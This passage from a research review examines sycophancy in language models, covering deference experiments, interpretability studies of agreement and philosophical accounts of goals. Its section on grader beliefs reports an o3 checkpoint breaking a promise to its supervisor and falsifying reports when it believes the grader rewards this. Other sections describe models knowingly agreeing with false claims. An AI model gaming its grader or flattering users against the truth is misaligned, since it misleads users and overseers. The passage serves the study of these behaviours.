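If deference to users is part of a general readiness to update, reducing it could make a model less likely to accept corrections from anyone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this with a mix of questions that models had first answered correctly and incorrectly. When the first answer was incorrect, the added claim endorsed the correct one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted the suggestions of credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and so missed many useful corrections.

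Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. They reduced deference to reliable sources as well as to users, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models). A developer who measured only agreement with users would see progress and miss the reduced deference to reliable sources.

The researchers also found evidence of a shared cause inside two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they picked 1,000 of each model's billions of weights whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely, and set them to zero. On new questions, Llama's rate of giving in to the user fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Both models' general abilities stayed close to normal, but they also responded less to reliable sources, including when those sources were right. When a reliable source gave Llama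 the correct answer, the model's shift towards that answer fell from 6.1 to 2.9 in log-odds.

When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the weights they selected matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours rely on some of the same weights, but far from all of them. Removing the weights had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or on validation in personal advice.

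Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that factual sycophancy occurs when a useful process goes wrong and gives a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves. They do not claim that models calculate by Bayes' rule. Their account describes how models now treat a false claim, so it does not rule out that human approval in training raised the weight of users' claims in the first place. It explains less about contested questions, where a user's preference is not evidence that one side is right.

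### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that is told who will grade it may suspect that it is being tested. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoid this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing the model's beliefs through training. They write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that describe what different parties want. They then train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wants one thing and the developer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never show an AI system acting on these preferences, because the model might imitate that behaviour.

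The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it and the developer opposes it − rate when the preferences are reversed

A large positive gap means the model follows its beliefs about the grader. A model that does what its developer wants would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both the grader and the developer would have a gap near zero.

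The researchers applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who valued honesty. When these preferences were swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

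Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four checkpoints, the model increasingly followed the grader rather than users, company leaders or an invented European law. Its choices among those other parties changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing the documents.

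These experiments concern graders on coding and honesty tasks, and did not test whether a model adopts users' opinions in chat. The researchers warn that a model may reason about graders in one setting and rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in another. The findings also come from a single training run, but they show that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it infers its grader rewards. A grade-seeking chatbot is therefore a realistic possibility.

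The same design could test sycophancy directly. One copy of a chatbot would learn that graders reward agreement and users want candour, and the other would learn that graders reward candour and users want agreement. Both would then respond to a user who says carbon taxes are useless. The first copy would agree more if the chatbot seeks high grades, and the second would agree more if it seeks users' approval. The two should behave much the same if the chatbot agrees from habit or because the user has persuaded it. The test would also need users who are right, because a model that has merely learned to value candour should still agree with them.

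A wish to please users may be hard to detect. To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom the grader and leadership versions favoured, but on three of four tests the user version seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training, since the original model already favoured graders. Until someone trains a version more strongly to please users, a negative result when testing for approval-seeking would be difficult to interpret.

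### When a user's label and opinion conflict

A user's profile can also conflict with their message. In the political experiment by Fu and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right when a "Committed Conservative" argued for a left-leaning policy. A model that was trying to win this user's approval, and was competent at it, would have moved left, towards the policy the user had just argued for.

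The inference applies only to particular models. When a profile accompanied an opinion, almost every model moved towards the opinion on average. The average shift was between 5.4 and 6.4 points when the profile matched the opinion, and between 3.9 and 5.0 when they conflicted. Kimi-K2.5 is also unusual because it leaned away from stated opinions even without a profile, so its move to the right may have been partly a reaction against the left-leaning argument.

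The models may also have treated the profile as an instruction to write for a conservative reader and the user's argument as material for the analysis. That would involve neither approval nor a stereotyping habit. The small check in which Fu and colleagues moved the profile doesn't rule this out, because a model could treat the profile as an instruction in either position.

How a request is framed can have a large effect. A model that would correct a false claim in conversation may write a leaflet based on it when asked. Botas and colleagues repeated their test with prompts that assigned a task, such as writing something that assumed a doubtful claim was true, instead of discussing the claim. They kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered to the user. Every model became more deferential. Claude Fable 5's score rose from about zero to 19, and the current flagship models scored between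 17 and 70.

But instructions can't explain every case in which a model uses what it knows about someone. When Jain and colleagues gave models raw conversation histories, the models' explanations of political topics matched a participant's views more closely if the models had correctly inferred that person's politics. A version of the political prompt that didn't mention how to use the profile would help separate the two explanations. If Kimi-K2.5 followed the label only when the prompt asked for an analysis suited to the reader, it would be following instructions, and the developer could fix the problem by rewriting the prompt.

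### Asking a copy that doesn't know who the user is

A chatbot can ask a fresh copy of itself for an answer that isn't influenced by the user's identity or opinion. It removes the biasing details from the request, sends the rest to the copy and reads the copy's reply before answering. Christian and Mazor (2026) call this self-blinding in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

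The test used 60 disputes, for example between flatmates over washing up. Every prompt contained both people's accounts in full, and versions differed only in which account came first and which one the user called "my side". Unlike a user's opinion on an exam question, this label is no evidence about who is right, so a model that was only weighing evidence should ignore it.

Calling an account the user's own raised the models' support for it, on average by 9.3 in log-odds for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A shift of 9.3 is enough to take the probability of backing one party from 1% to 99%. Some of this effect may come from the answer format. The models had to answer "You" or "Them", so a preference for the word "You" would look the same as a preference for the user.

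Instructions did not reliably remove the bias. Qwen2.5 remained heavily biased towards the user whatever the researchers told it, and GPT-4.1 became biased against the user, by 5.9, when told not to be sycophantic. In a related experiment on decisions such as loans and promotions, the researchers asked the models to answer as if they hadn't been given the person's race or gender. This moved the answers further from those the models gave when that information was left out. The average distance rose from 1.3 to 5.5 for Qwen2.5 and from 3.9 to 9.2 for GPT-4.1. The models evidently couldn't predict what they would have said without the information.

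Showing the models the blinded copy's verdict worked much better. Christian and Mazor gave the copy random letters in place of "my side" and "their side". GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict in 79% of cases and Qwen2.5 in 85%, which greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it.

In the remaining cases, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The reported rates for Qwen2.5 were 94% and 89%, although these are inconsistent with its overall figure of 85%. Christian and Mazor interpret the difference as knowing sycophancy, because the models had seen an unbiased answer and still overruled it more often when doing so favoured the user.

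That goes further than the evidence. The models had access to a better answer, but the experiment doesn't show that they expected approval for rejecting it. The same bias towards "my side" that distorted the first judgement could also affect how a model weighs the copy's verdict, without any aim behind it. The comparison does show that the user's label caused the slant, and that the same model can reach a different verdict from the same facts. To find out whether expected approval explains the overruling, researchers could repeat the test with an answer the user will never see.

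Self-blinding also takes extra computation and time, and the two models rarely used it against sycophancy unless the researchers arranged it for them. When the models did use it, they often left out information that the copy needed. The complaint about rich city types is harder to remove from a request than a stored profile, because the chatbot has to recognise the stereotype first. Blinding can also remove useful evidence. If the user who is right 90% of the time says B, the model should switch from A to B, but a copy that never receives the user's opinion will still answer A.

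## What happens inside a model when it agrees

Researchers who have a model's weights can check whether it represents a better answer while it is agreeing with a user. They can also change parts of the network to find out which ones produce the agreement. Deliberate sycophancy requires that the model still represents a better answer, expects approval, and agrees because of that expectation. This research provides evidence mostly about the first condition and much less about the other two.

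### Reading and changing a network

A language model processes text in layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to the values in that list. The model's next word depends on the last token's activations after the final layer. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens, so a head can carry information from the user's opinion to the last token. Llama 3.1 8B, which is used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 1,024 heads.

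Some methods only read the activations. A probe can show that a piece of information is present, but the model may not use it. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, which shows whether an answer has formed by that layer.

Other methods change the model's activations directly. For steering, researchers often average the activations over examples that show a behaviour, subtract the average over examples that don't, and add the resulting direction to the activations while the model runs. In patching, they run the model on two versions of a prompt, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero. These interventions give better evidence of causes than probes do, although a steering direction may change several things at once.

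All of this requires open models, and most of those studied are small and date from 2024. One exception is *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), which instructed three Qwen3.5 models to write sycophantic and independent answers, then compared the two to identify features associated with sycophancy. None of the studies here looks inside a current commercial chatbot.

### How an opinion redirects the answer

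Chen and colleagues traced a user's stated opinion through Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and engineering. In their main example, the model correctly answers D, helium, when asked plainly, but switches to B, hydrogen, when the user says "I believe the answer is (B)". Among questions the model reliably answered correctly, 32.8% had at least one wrong option that could sway it in this way. The researchers traced only those cases.

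To separate the handling of an opinion from the ordinary business of picking an answer, they added a version with no opinion in which helium and hydrogen swapped labels. The model's answer changes from D to B here too, but this time B is correct. They then copied the last token's activations from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back towards D:

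recovery = (gap after patching − gap before patching) ÷ (gap in the plain run − gap before patching)

The gap is the model's score for D minus its score for B. If the gap is 4 in the plain run, −2 when the model agrees with the user, and 1 after patching, then patching restores 3 of the 6 points lost, so recovery is 0.5.

In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17, so the model retrieves its answer at layer 17. The logit lens gave the same result. But when the user had stated an opinion, patching began to help at about layer 12, so some information about the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves its answer.

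A few early attention heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, carry this signal. Replacing the output of four heads with their output from the plain run cut agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Switching off a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points on the prompts with wrong opinions and lowered it by at most 6 points on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

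The heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice, which later heads look up. They don't just copy a letter, since eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the questions had no answer options, when the user disagreed only after the model had answered, and when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it. Copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying a retrieval head's output did.

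Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't suggest another answer, and it affects the model differently from stating an opinion. Only four of the ten most important early attention heads were the same in both cases. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer and appeared to suppress it. Gemma changed its answer in response to this kind of doubt on only 0.8% of questions, too few to analyse.

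The evidence that the model withholds the right answer is mixed. Disabling the opinion heads restores many right answers, so the model clearly retains the knowledge. But when it agrees with the user, its retrieval heads carry the user's answer, and the trace shows no stage at which the model retrieves helium and then overrides it. This looks more like misdirected retrieval than withholding, though the trace covers only the last token. After "Are you sure?", some heads encode the right answer, but the model has just written that answer in the conversation, so this is weak evidence of a private belief.

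Chen and colleagues did not look for a representation of approval, but one of their checks gives a reason to doubt that the opinion heads depend on one. To compare Llama with its base model, they replaced the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)". Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in both models, so much of the mechanism comes from pretraining and responds even when the view is not attributed to anyone. Post-training more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest early heads and left the retrieval heads almost unchanged.

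The heads may therefore have a more general function. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found this for the weights whose removal weakened both sycophancy and useful updating. Chen and colleagues tested the ablated model on plain questions and on questions that included a wrong opinion, but did not report whether it could still learn from a user who was right.

Llama answers these questions immediately, whereas reasoning models write out intermediate steps first. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) studied four reasoning models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, using more than 200,000 alternative continuations to find individual sentences that commit a model to agreeing.

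### What post-training adds

Some stages of post-training may contribute more to sycophancy than others. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The base models agreed with users' stated opinions about 72% of the time, which rose to 80–92% after fine-tuning on example answers. Over the same stage, social sycophancy, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful framing, rose from 41–53% to 75–84%. Training on preferences then increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

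These are agreement rates, so they don't isolate the effect of the user's opinion. The pattern also differed when users disputed a correct answer, with all three base models backing down more often than the fine-tuned versions. Still, the results make it hard to attribute most of the social sycophancy in these models to preference training.

The example answers used in post-training may teach a model that it is talking to somebody and should reply, rather than continue the text as a base model does. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) call this quality addressivity, a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, and test whether it contributes to sycophancy. They look for it in three cues: the chat format that marks the user's turn, instructions to respond to someone, and first-person wording such as "I think".

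The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each cue, they compared matched texts with and without the cue and chose the features whose activity differed most. Removing the corresponding directions usually made the models worse at identifying who was being addressed in a group conversation. This happened in both base and post-trained models, so both had some way of recognising an addressee.

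Steering along these directions changed sycophancy much more reliably after post-training:

| Model | Significant changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0 of 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 58 of 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 4 of 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 54 of 60 |

When challenged, post-trained Gemma abandoned a correct answer 75% of the time. Strengthening the feature for conversational instructions raised the rate to 85%, and steering it the other way lowered the rate to 74%. Steering random features had no comparable effect.

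The contrast is a little less clear than the table suggests. Two of Llama's features turned out to be the same one, so some of its 60 results are duplicates. In a separate test with two possible verdicts, strengthening an addressivity feature made base Llama clear users of wrongdoing about 20 percentage points more often, compared with 37 points for the post-trained version. Base Llama therefore already had some of the connection, and post-training strengthened it.

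Sun and colleagues then tested whether the connection depends on whom the model is addressing. They trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter base versions of Gemma 2 on conversations in which the other speaker was labelled "John" instead of "user". They tested the models with John and with five names from different cultural backgrounds that were not used as labels in training. The larger model gave up correct answers 55% of the time for John and 54% for the others. For the smaller model, the rates were 56% and 59%. Scores for social sycophancy were also similar.

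Fine-tuning on examples was again enough to produce much of the behaviour. It raised the rate at which the smaller model abandoned correct answers from 2% to 63%, and preference training then lowered the rate to 56%. The larger model's rate was already 58% before fine-tuning, so training did not create that behaviour, but it did make the model much more likely to validate users.

An approval-seeking chatbot needs someone to please, so we would expect its sycophancy to be linked to the presence of an addressee. A habit of being agreeable in conversation would produce the same link. The John result doesn't separate the two explanations, because either kind of chatbot could treat every name alike. But it may explain why Shapira, Cheng and Orgad saw no change when they told models that the user would not see the answer. If a conversational format is enough to trigger agreement, telling the model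 who will read the reply may make little difference.

### Agreement and praise come apart

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions inside the network for repeating a false claim, repeating a true one and praising the user. They used simple sums and facts that the models could answer. A user might say that 18 − 12 is 5, for instance, and the reply could agree or disagree, with or without praise for the user. The result suggests that sycophancy does not all come from a single tendency to please, which might be expected to make agreement and flattery rise and fall together.

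In Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity fell to about 0.07. The direction for praise was largely unrelated to both kinds of agreement in all layers.

Steering could also change one behaviour without much effect on the others. Steering Qwen3-30B towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1 point. The behaviours were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9. If a developer stopped a chatbot from endorsing false claims about carbon taxes, it might therefore still praise users for their independent minds.

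This is evidence against a single internal mechanism for sycophancy. Agreement and praise could still serve a common aim, because a system whose goal was approval could use them as separate means, as people do.

The model's internal distinction between agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones is more relevant to whether sycophancy is deliberate. Both kinds of reply repeat what the user said, so to distinguish them the network must also represent something about whether the claim is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is an "induced policy, not just an echo bias". But the unsteered model almost never agreed with these false claims, so the researchers had to supply replies that agreed. A model can represent an error in a reply written for it without having withheld anything itself.

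### Does the model still represent the right answer?

Answers that a model produces itself are a better test. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) first asked models exam questions with no information about the user. They then repeated each question with a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and stated an answer. When a model abandoned its original answer for the user's, they labelled the result "sycophantic lying". They paired each of these cases with one in which the model kept its original answer. The two prompts differed only in the answer the user stated.

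Probes trained on these pairs scored above 0.95 at separating the two kinds of answer in Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements, such as "a triangle has three sides", scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic answers, even though they transferred well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. The first result therefore does not by itself show that the model knew it was saying something false.

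Ying and colleagues' explanation is that the model encodes the falsehood of its sycophantic answers in a different direction. As evidence, they trained a single probe on all the kinds of data, and it performed well on each. However, the training data included the sycophantic answers, so the probe may have combined several different signals.

Alternatively, the user may have persuaded the model. If the model now represented the user's answer as true, an ordinary truth probe would not distinguish the sycophantic answer from the original one and would score close to 0.5. The specialised probe could then be detecting something else, such as a conflict between the user's claim and what the model would otherwise have said. Calling these answers lies assumes that the model was not persuaded. Repeating the experiment with a user who claims no expertise would make persuasion less likely.

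The ordinary probes worked less well on sycophantic answers after post-training. In one comparison, they scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the way post-training reorganises the model helps explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The lower scores could equally mean that chat models accept users' claims more readily.

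A probe may also find a direction that has little effect on what the model says. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along most truth directions specific to one kind of statement strengthened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the sycophancy-specific direction weakened it. The effects were small. The questions contained no user opinion, so the test doesn't show what the sycophancy-specific direction does when the model is agreeing with someone.

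Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, identified attention heads shared between sycophancy and lying. Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found these heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads probably track truthfulness and not the opinion itself. If so, they are evidence that a model registers the error, but not that these heads cause it to agree.

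### Three proposed motives

Among these researchers, only Jain, Yost and Abdullah looked for something like a motive. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to adopt warm, approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding modes. An outside judge identified the mode correctly 57.8% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but it recognised only 19% of the conflict-avoiding replies, compared with 72% of the approval-seeking ones. Probes separated the modes completely from layer 14, the earliest layer they examined.

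The instructions may help explain that gap. Each mode had its own, and the activations carry information about the whole prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which instructions Gemma had been given, whereas the outside judge had only the reply.

To check this, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios without any persona. A probe trained on these separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% from layer 22. But each mode came with a different kind of situation. The warm scenarios involved a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the approval-seeking ones offered a reward such as a promotion, and the conflict-avoiding ones featured somebody angry or threatening. The probe might have detected the situation, which the activations would encode even if Gemma had no motive.

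If the modes were general motives, a probe trained on the personas should also classify them correctly in the scenarios. Without adjustment, its accuracy at layer 18 was 35%, compared with 33% for guessing. After the researchers corrected for the overall difference between prompts with and without personas, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. So some of the pattern carries over, but the probe could be detecting features of the situations rather than motives, if the personas made Gemma attend to those same features.

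The interventions provide little evidence that these representations drive the replies. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced about 98% of the shift caused by the instructions. But removing a mode's directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. Gemma can evidently produce the behaviour without these directions, even though adding them is enough to imitate it.

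Jain and colleagues found that when Gemma was given no persona, its activations were nearest to the conflict-avoiding mode 85% of the time. They suggest that chatbots may be conflict-avoidant by default. But the text of the same replies was most often closest to the approval-seeking mode. The activation result is weak evidence of a hidden motive, because even a neutral prompt's activations must be nearest to one of the modes. A more informative experiment would put a reward for agreement and a threat of conflict in the same scenario, then remove each one in turn.

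### Assuming that the user wants reassurance

A chatbot might agree too readily because it has misjudged what the user is asking for. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user probably wanted, and called the answers Verbalized Assumptions. For personal dilemmas of the kind that tend to produce sycophancy, the most common two-word phrase in these answers was "seeking validation". When Reddit readers had judged the person posting to be in the wrong, the phrase appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini's.

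A model could invent such a description when asked, so the researchers looked for a matching signal inside Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had models rate prompts from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, including whether the user wanted validation, wanted information or was right, and trained probes to predict these ratings from the Llamas' activations. Steering along the probes' directions generally had the expected effect. Replies became more validating when the researchers strengthened the assumption that the user wanted support or validation, and less validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help.

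Neplenbroek and colleagues had used similar methods to change a model's picture of who the user was. In this study, the researchers instead changed the model's assumptions about what the user wanted. This worked better than steering sycophancy directly, which could cut a measure of overall answer quality by more than half. Steering the assumptions lowered that measure by about 10% at most, at the strengths the researchers used. However, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity had the unwanted effect of making replies vaguer. The effects on factual sycophancy were weak and inconsistent, so these assumptions may explain sycophancy towards someone asking whether they were wrong to shout at a relative, but not towards someone claiming that carbon taxes do nothing.

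The assumption may come from conversations between people. Crowdworkers judged 48 messages written to hint at a wish for reassurance. When the message was to another person, 94% of their responses said the writer mainly wanted emotional support or validation. When they imagined sending it to an AI system, 58% expected that kind of support. The models' ratings were closer to what people want from each other. However, people's stated expectations may differ from what they prefer when they read the replies.

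This comes closer than the other studies to finding an internal cause related to pleasing the user, but it doesn't show an expectation of approval. A chatbot that wasn't seeking approval would also offer comfort if it represented the user as wanting comfort, and its mistake would be about how to help. Most of the ratings used to train the probes came from other models, so the directions may partly reflect emotional language in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues warn that an unidentified factor may be causing the effect, and they don't claim that the assumptions are beliefs.

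To test whether expected approval has a separate influence on agreement, researchers would need to find a direction in the model's activations that represents "this reply will please the user" and weaken it without changing how the model represents the user's needs. If the model then agreed less often, and researchers could still read the right answer from its activations before it replied, the case for deliberate sycophancy would be much stronger.

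## Learned goal or pattern matching

Suppose researchers found a direction that represents "this reply will please the user", and weakening it made a chatbot agree less. Some philosophers would conclude that the chatbot had the goal of pleasing people. Others would say it could have had that goal without such a direction, and still others would say it was only playing a role. They disagree about what a goal is, so it helps to know what chatbot behaviour each account predicts.

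### Goals as patterns that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the most permissive account. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. In Dennett's view, if this reliably predicts a wide range of behaviour, the system really has those beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

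Attributing a goal to a system can seem too easy. Dennett considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, which predicts that it won't move. The prediction is correct but worthless, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and the desire was invented to fit. The goal "match the user" is just as uninformative if someone chooses it after watching a chatbot agree and never uses it to predict anything new.

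Dennett also argues that goals exist even for observers who know enough physics to predict behaviour without them. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from the motion of particles, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares in General Motors. But they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. That pattern is real whether or not anyone looks for it. Similarly, someone who could calculate every activation in a chatbot might overlook that its compliments, omissions and agreement all occurred where they would please the user.

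*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies a similar view, called interpretationism, to language models. It argues that when a model uses a new name to refer to something, this is easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing the details of the network. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such behaviour is not evidence that a system really has these states. But that assumes having a goal involves more than Dennett allows, which is the point in dispute. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that it is harmless to say a phone "thinks" we are in the car park because nobody takes the remark seriously, but people may take similar remarks about a chatbot seriously.

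Bennett (1993) makes a more useful criticism of Dennett in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He objects to attributing beliefs and desires to thermostats, and would allow such attributions only where they unite episodes that have nothing simpler in common, which he calls the unity condition. An animal that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical fails the condition, because one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement. An animal that responds to many different sights and smells with many different movements may meet it, if the only thing these responses have in common is that they tend to bring it food.

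A chatbot that only repeats whatever follows the words "I think" would fail Bennett's condition, but one that agreed, praised, changed the subject or left out a fact, depending on what would please a particular user, could meet it. An experiment that uses one kind of cue and counts one kind of response can't distinguish between these chatbots.

### Goals as internal representations

Many AI researchers want evidence from inside the system. Ngo and colleagues describe a system as planning towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models, which estimate the current situation, the results of an action and the reward. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and scores the results. If its reward model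 reliably represents desirable outcomes, researchers can identify those outcomes as its goal. A sycophantic chatbot that planned this way would predict how the user would react to several possible replies and choose the most pleasing.

A chatbot has no separate component of this kind, though a single network might learn to do the same thing implicitly. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that networks can have the necessary elements, but they consider it an open question how far existing networks plan in this way. Hadshar suggested in 2023 that the evidence for goal misgeneralisation might be weak because systems were not yet goal-directed enough to show it, or because it does not affect AI systems at all.

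Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate requirements for having beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. A chatbot might therefore represent the effects of a carbon tax, the user's politics and what the user would like to hear. But its representation of what the user would like to hear would be part of a goal only if it guided the choice of reply.

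The best argument for looking inside is that two systems can behave identically in every test so far and still behave differently in the next one. Dennett accepts that internal structure matters, but he thinks we first find that the intentional stance works, and then interpret some internal states as representations because of their role in controlling behaviour. Whether those states correspond neatly to the beliefs and desires we attributed is a further empirical question. He also argues that the more versatile a system's behaviour is, the more it limits what could be happening inside. The disagreement therefore matters most for systems with a narrow range of behaviour, which may include a chatbot that agrees in only one way.

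### Agreement as role-play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot built on a language model continues a dialogue in character. The character may have beliefs and goals, but the underlying system has none. The prompt and the conversation only partly specify the character, so the model keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation continues. They compare this to improvised theatre.

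Users help determine which character a chatbot plays, often without meaning to. Someone who complains that rich city types support carbon taxes may prompt the chatbot to continue as a sympathetic listener who shares the complaint. The pattern-matching account is attractive mainly because it needs no special mechanism for sycophancy, only training text in which people often agree with one another.

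Role-play can still be tested by regenerating a chatbot's reply many times and varying what the listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways a chatbot might give false information. If it is making things up, the regenerated answers should differ widely in meaning. If it is playing an honest character with wrong information, they should hardly vary. If it is playing a deceiver, the answers may also be consistent within one conversation, but they should change with what the listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A chatbot would resemble the dealer if it called carbon taxes useless to lay people who already thought so, but not to like-minded economists who would spot the error. It would look less calculating if it agreed with both groups.

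Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models and acknowledge that it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after fine-tuning. This is an important limitation because Yang and colleagues, who compared the training stages of three open models, found that much of the sycophancy appeared during fine-tuning.

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether a model's agreement with users depends on the character it plays. They wrote 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small open models rate each one on a standard agreeableness questionnaire. The models then answered 4,950 prompts in character, each with a user giving an opinion and asking for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed more often, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.87. We would expect this on the role-play account.

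But in those same nine models, the characters agreed less on average than the default assistant. On a scale where 1 means always agreeing, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 as the default assistant and 0.05 on average in character. If sycophancy is role-play, the assistant must be an unusually agreeable character, and something in training must have made it that way. The size of the drop is uncertain because software scored the replies by matching keywords and patterns, which may have missed agreement expressed in a character's own style.

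In the political experiment by Fu and colleagues, personas explained up to 24.9% of the variation in the models' stances but hardly affected how far users could shift those stances. A model convincingly playing a partisan should be hard to win over to the other side, so the models seem to have adopted the personas' politics while keeping the assistant's responsiveness to users. This doesn't contradict the finding about agreeable characters, because the personas described voters' politics and backgrounds rather than their temperaments.

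### A bundle of policies that training selects from

Agreement might also need neither a goal nor a character. A chatbot may contain many policies, each a rule for responding in certain contexts, and training may change how often it follows each one. Barzdukas and colleagues write the idealised mixture described earlier as

probability of reply y to prompt x = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

where each π is a fixed policy and the weights w add up to 1. They describe this as a special case of Mallen and Shlegeris's "behavioural selection model", a more general account of how training selects among patterns of behaviour.

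In this set-up, reinforcement learning pushes each policy up or down by an amount proportional to

weight × (policy's reward − average reward)

The toy chatbot starts with a weight of 0.5 on matching the user, 0.3 on accuracy and 0.2 on a worse rule. If the first two always earn 1 point in training and the last earns nothing, the average reward is 0.8, and the pushes on the three rules are 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. Matching the user gets a bigger push than accuracy only because the chatbot already did it more often. The calculation doesn't depend on how either rule would treat users who are wrong.

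The "Alice and Bob" demonstration shows selection in a real but very small language model. Barzdukas and colleagues first fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,500 short transcripts until it answered as either character about equally often. They then rewarded correct answers to A-labelled questions, without rewarding either name, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A-labelled questions but fell from 0.40 to 0 on identical questions labelled B, because Alice refuses those. Training on B-labelled questions instead made Bob the dominant character.

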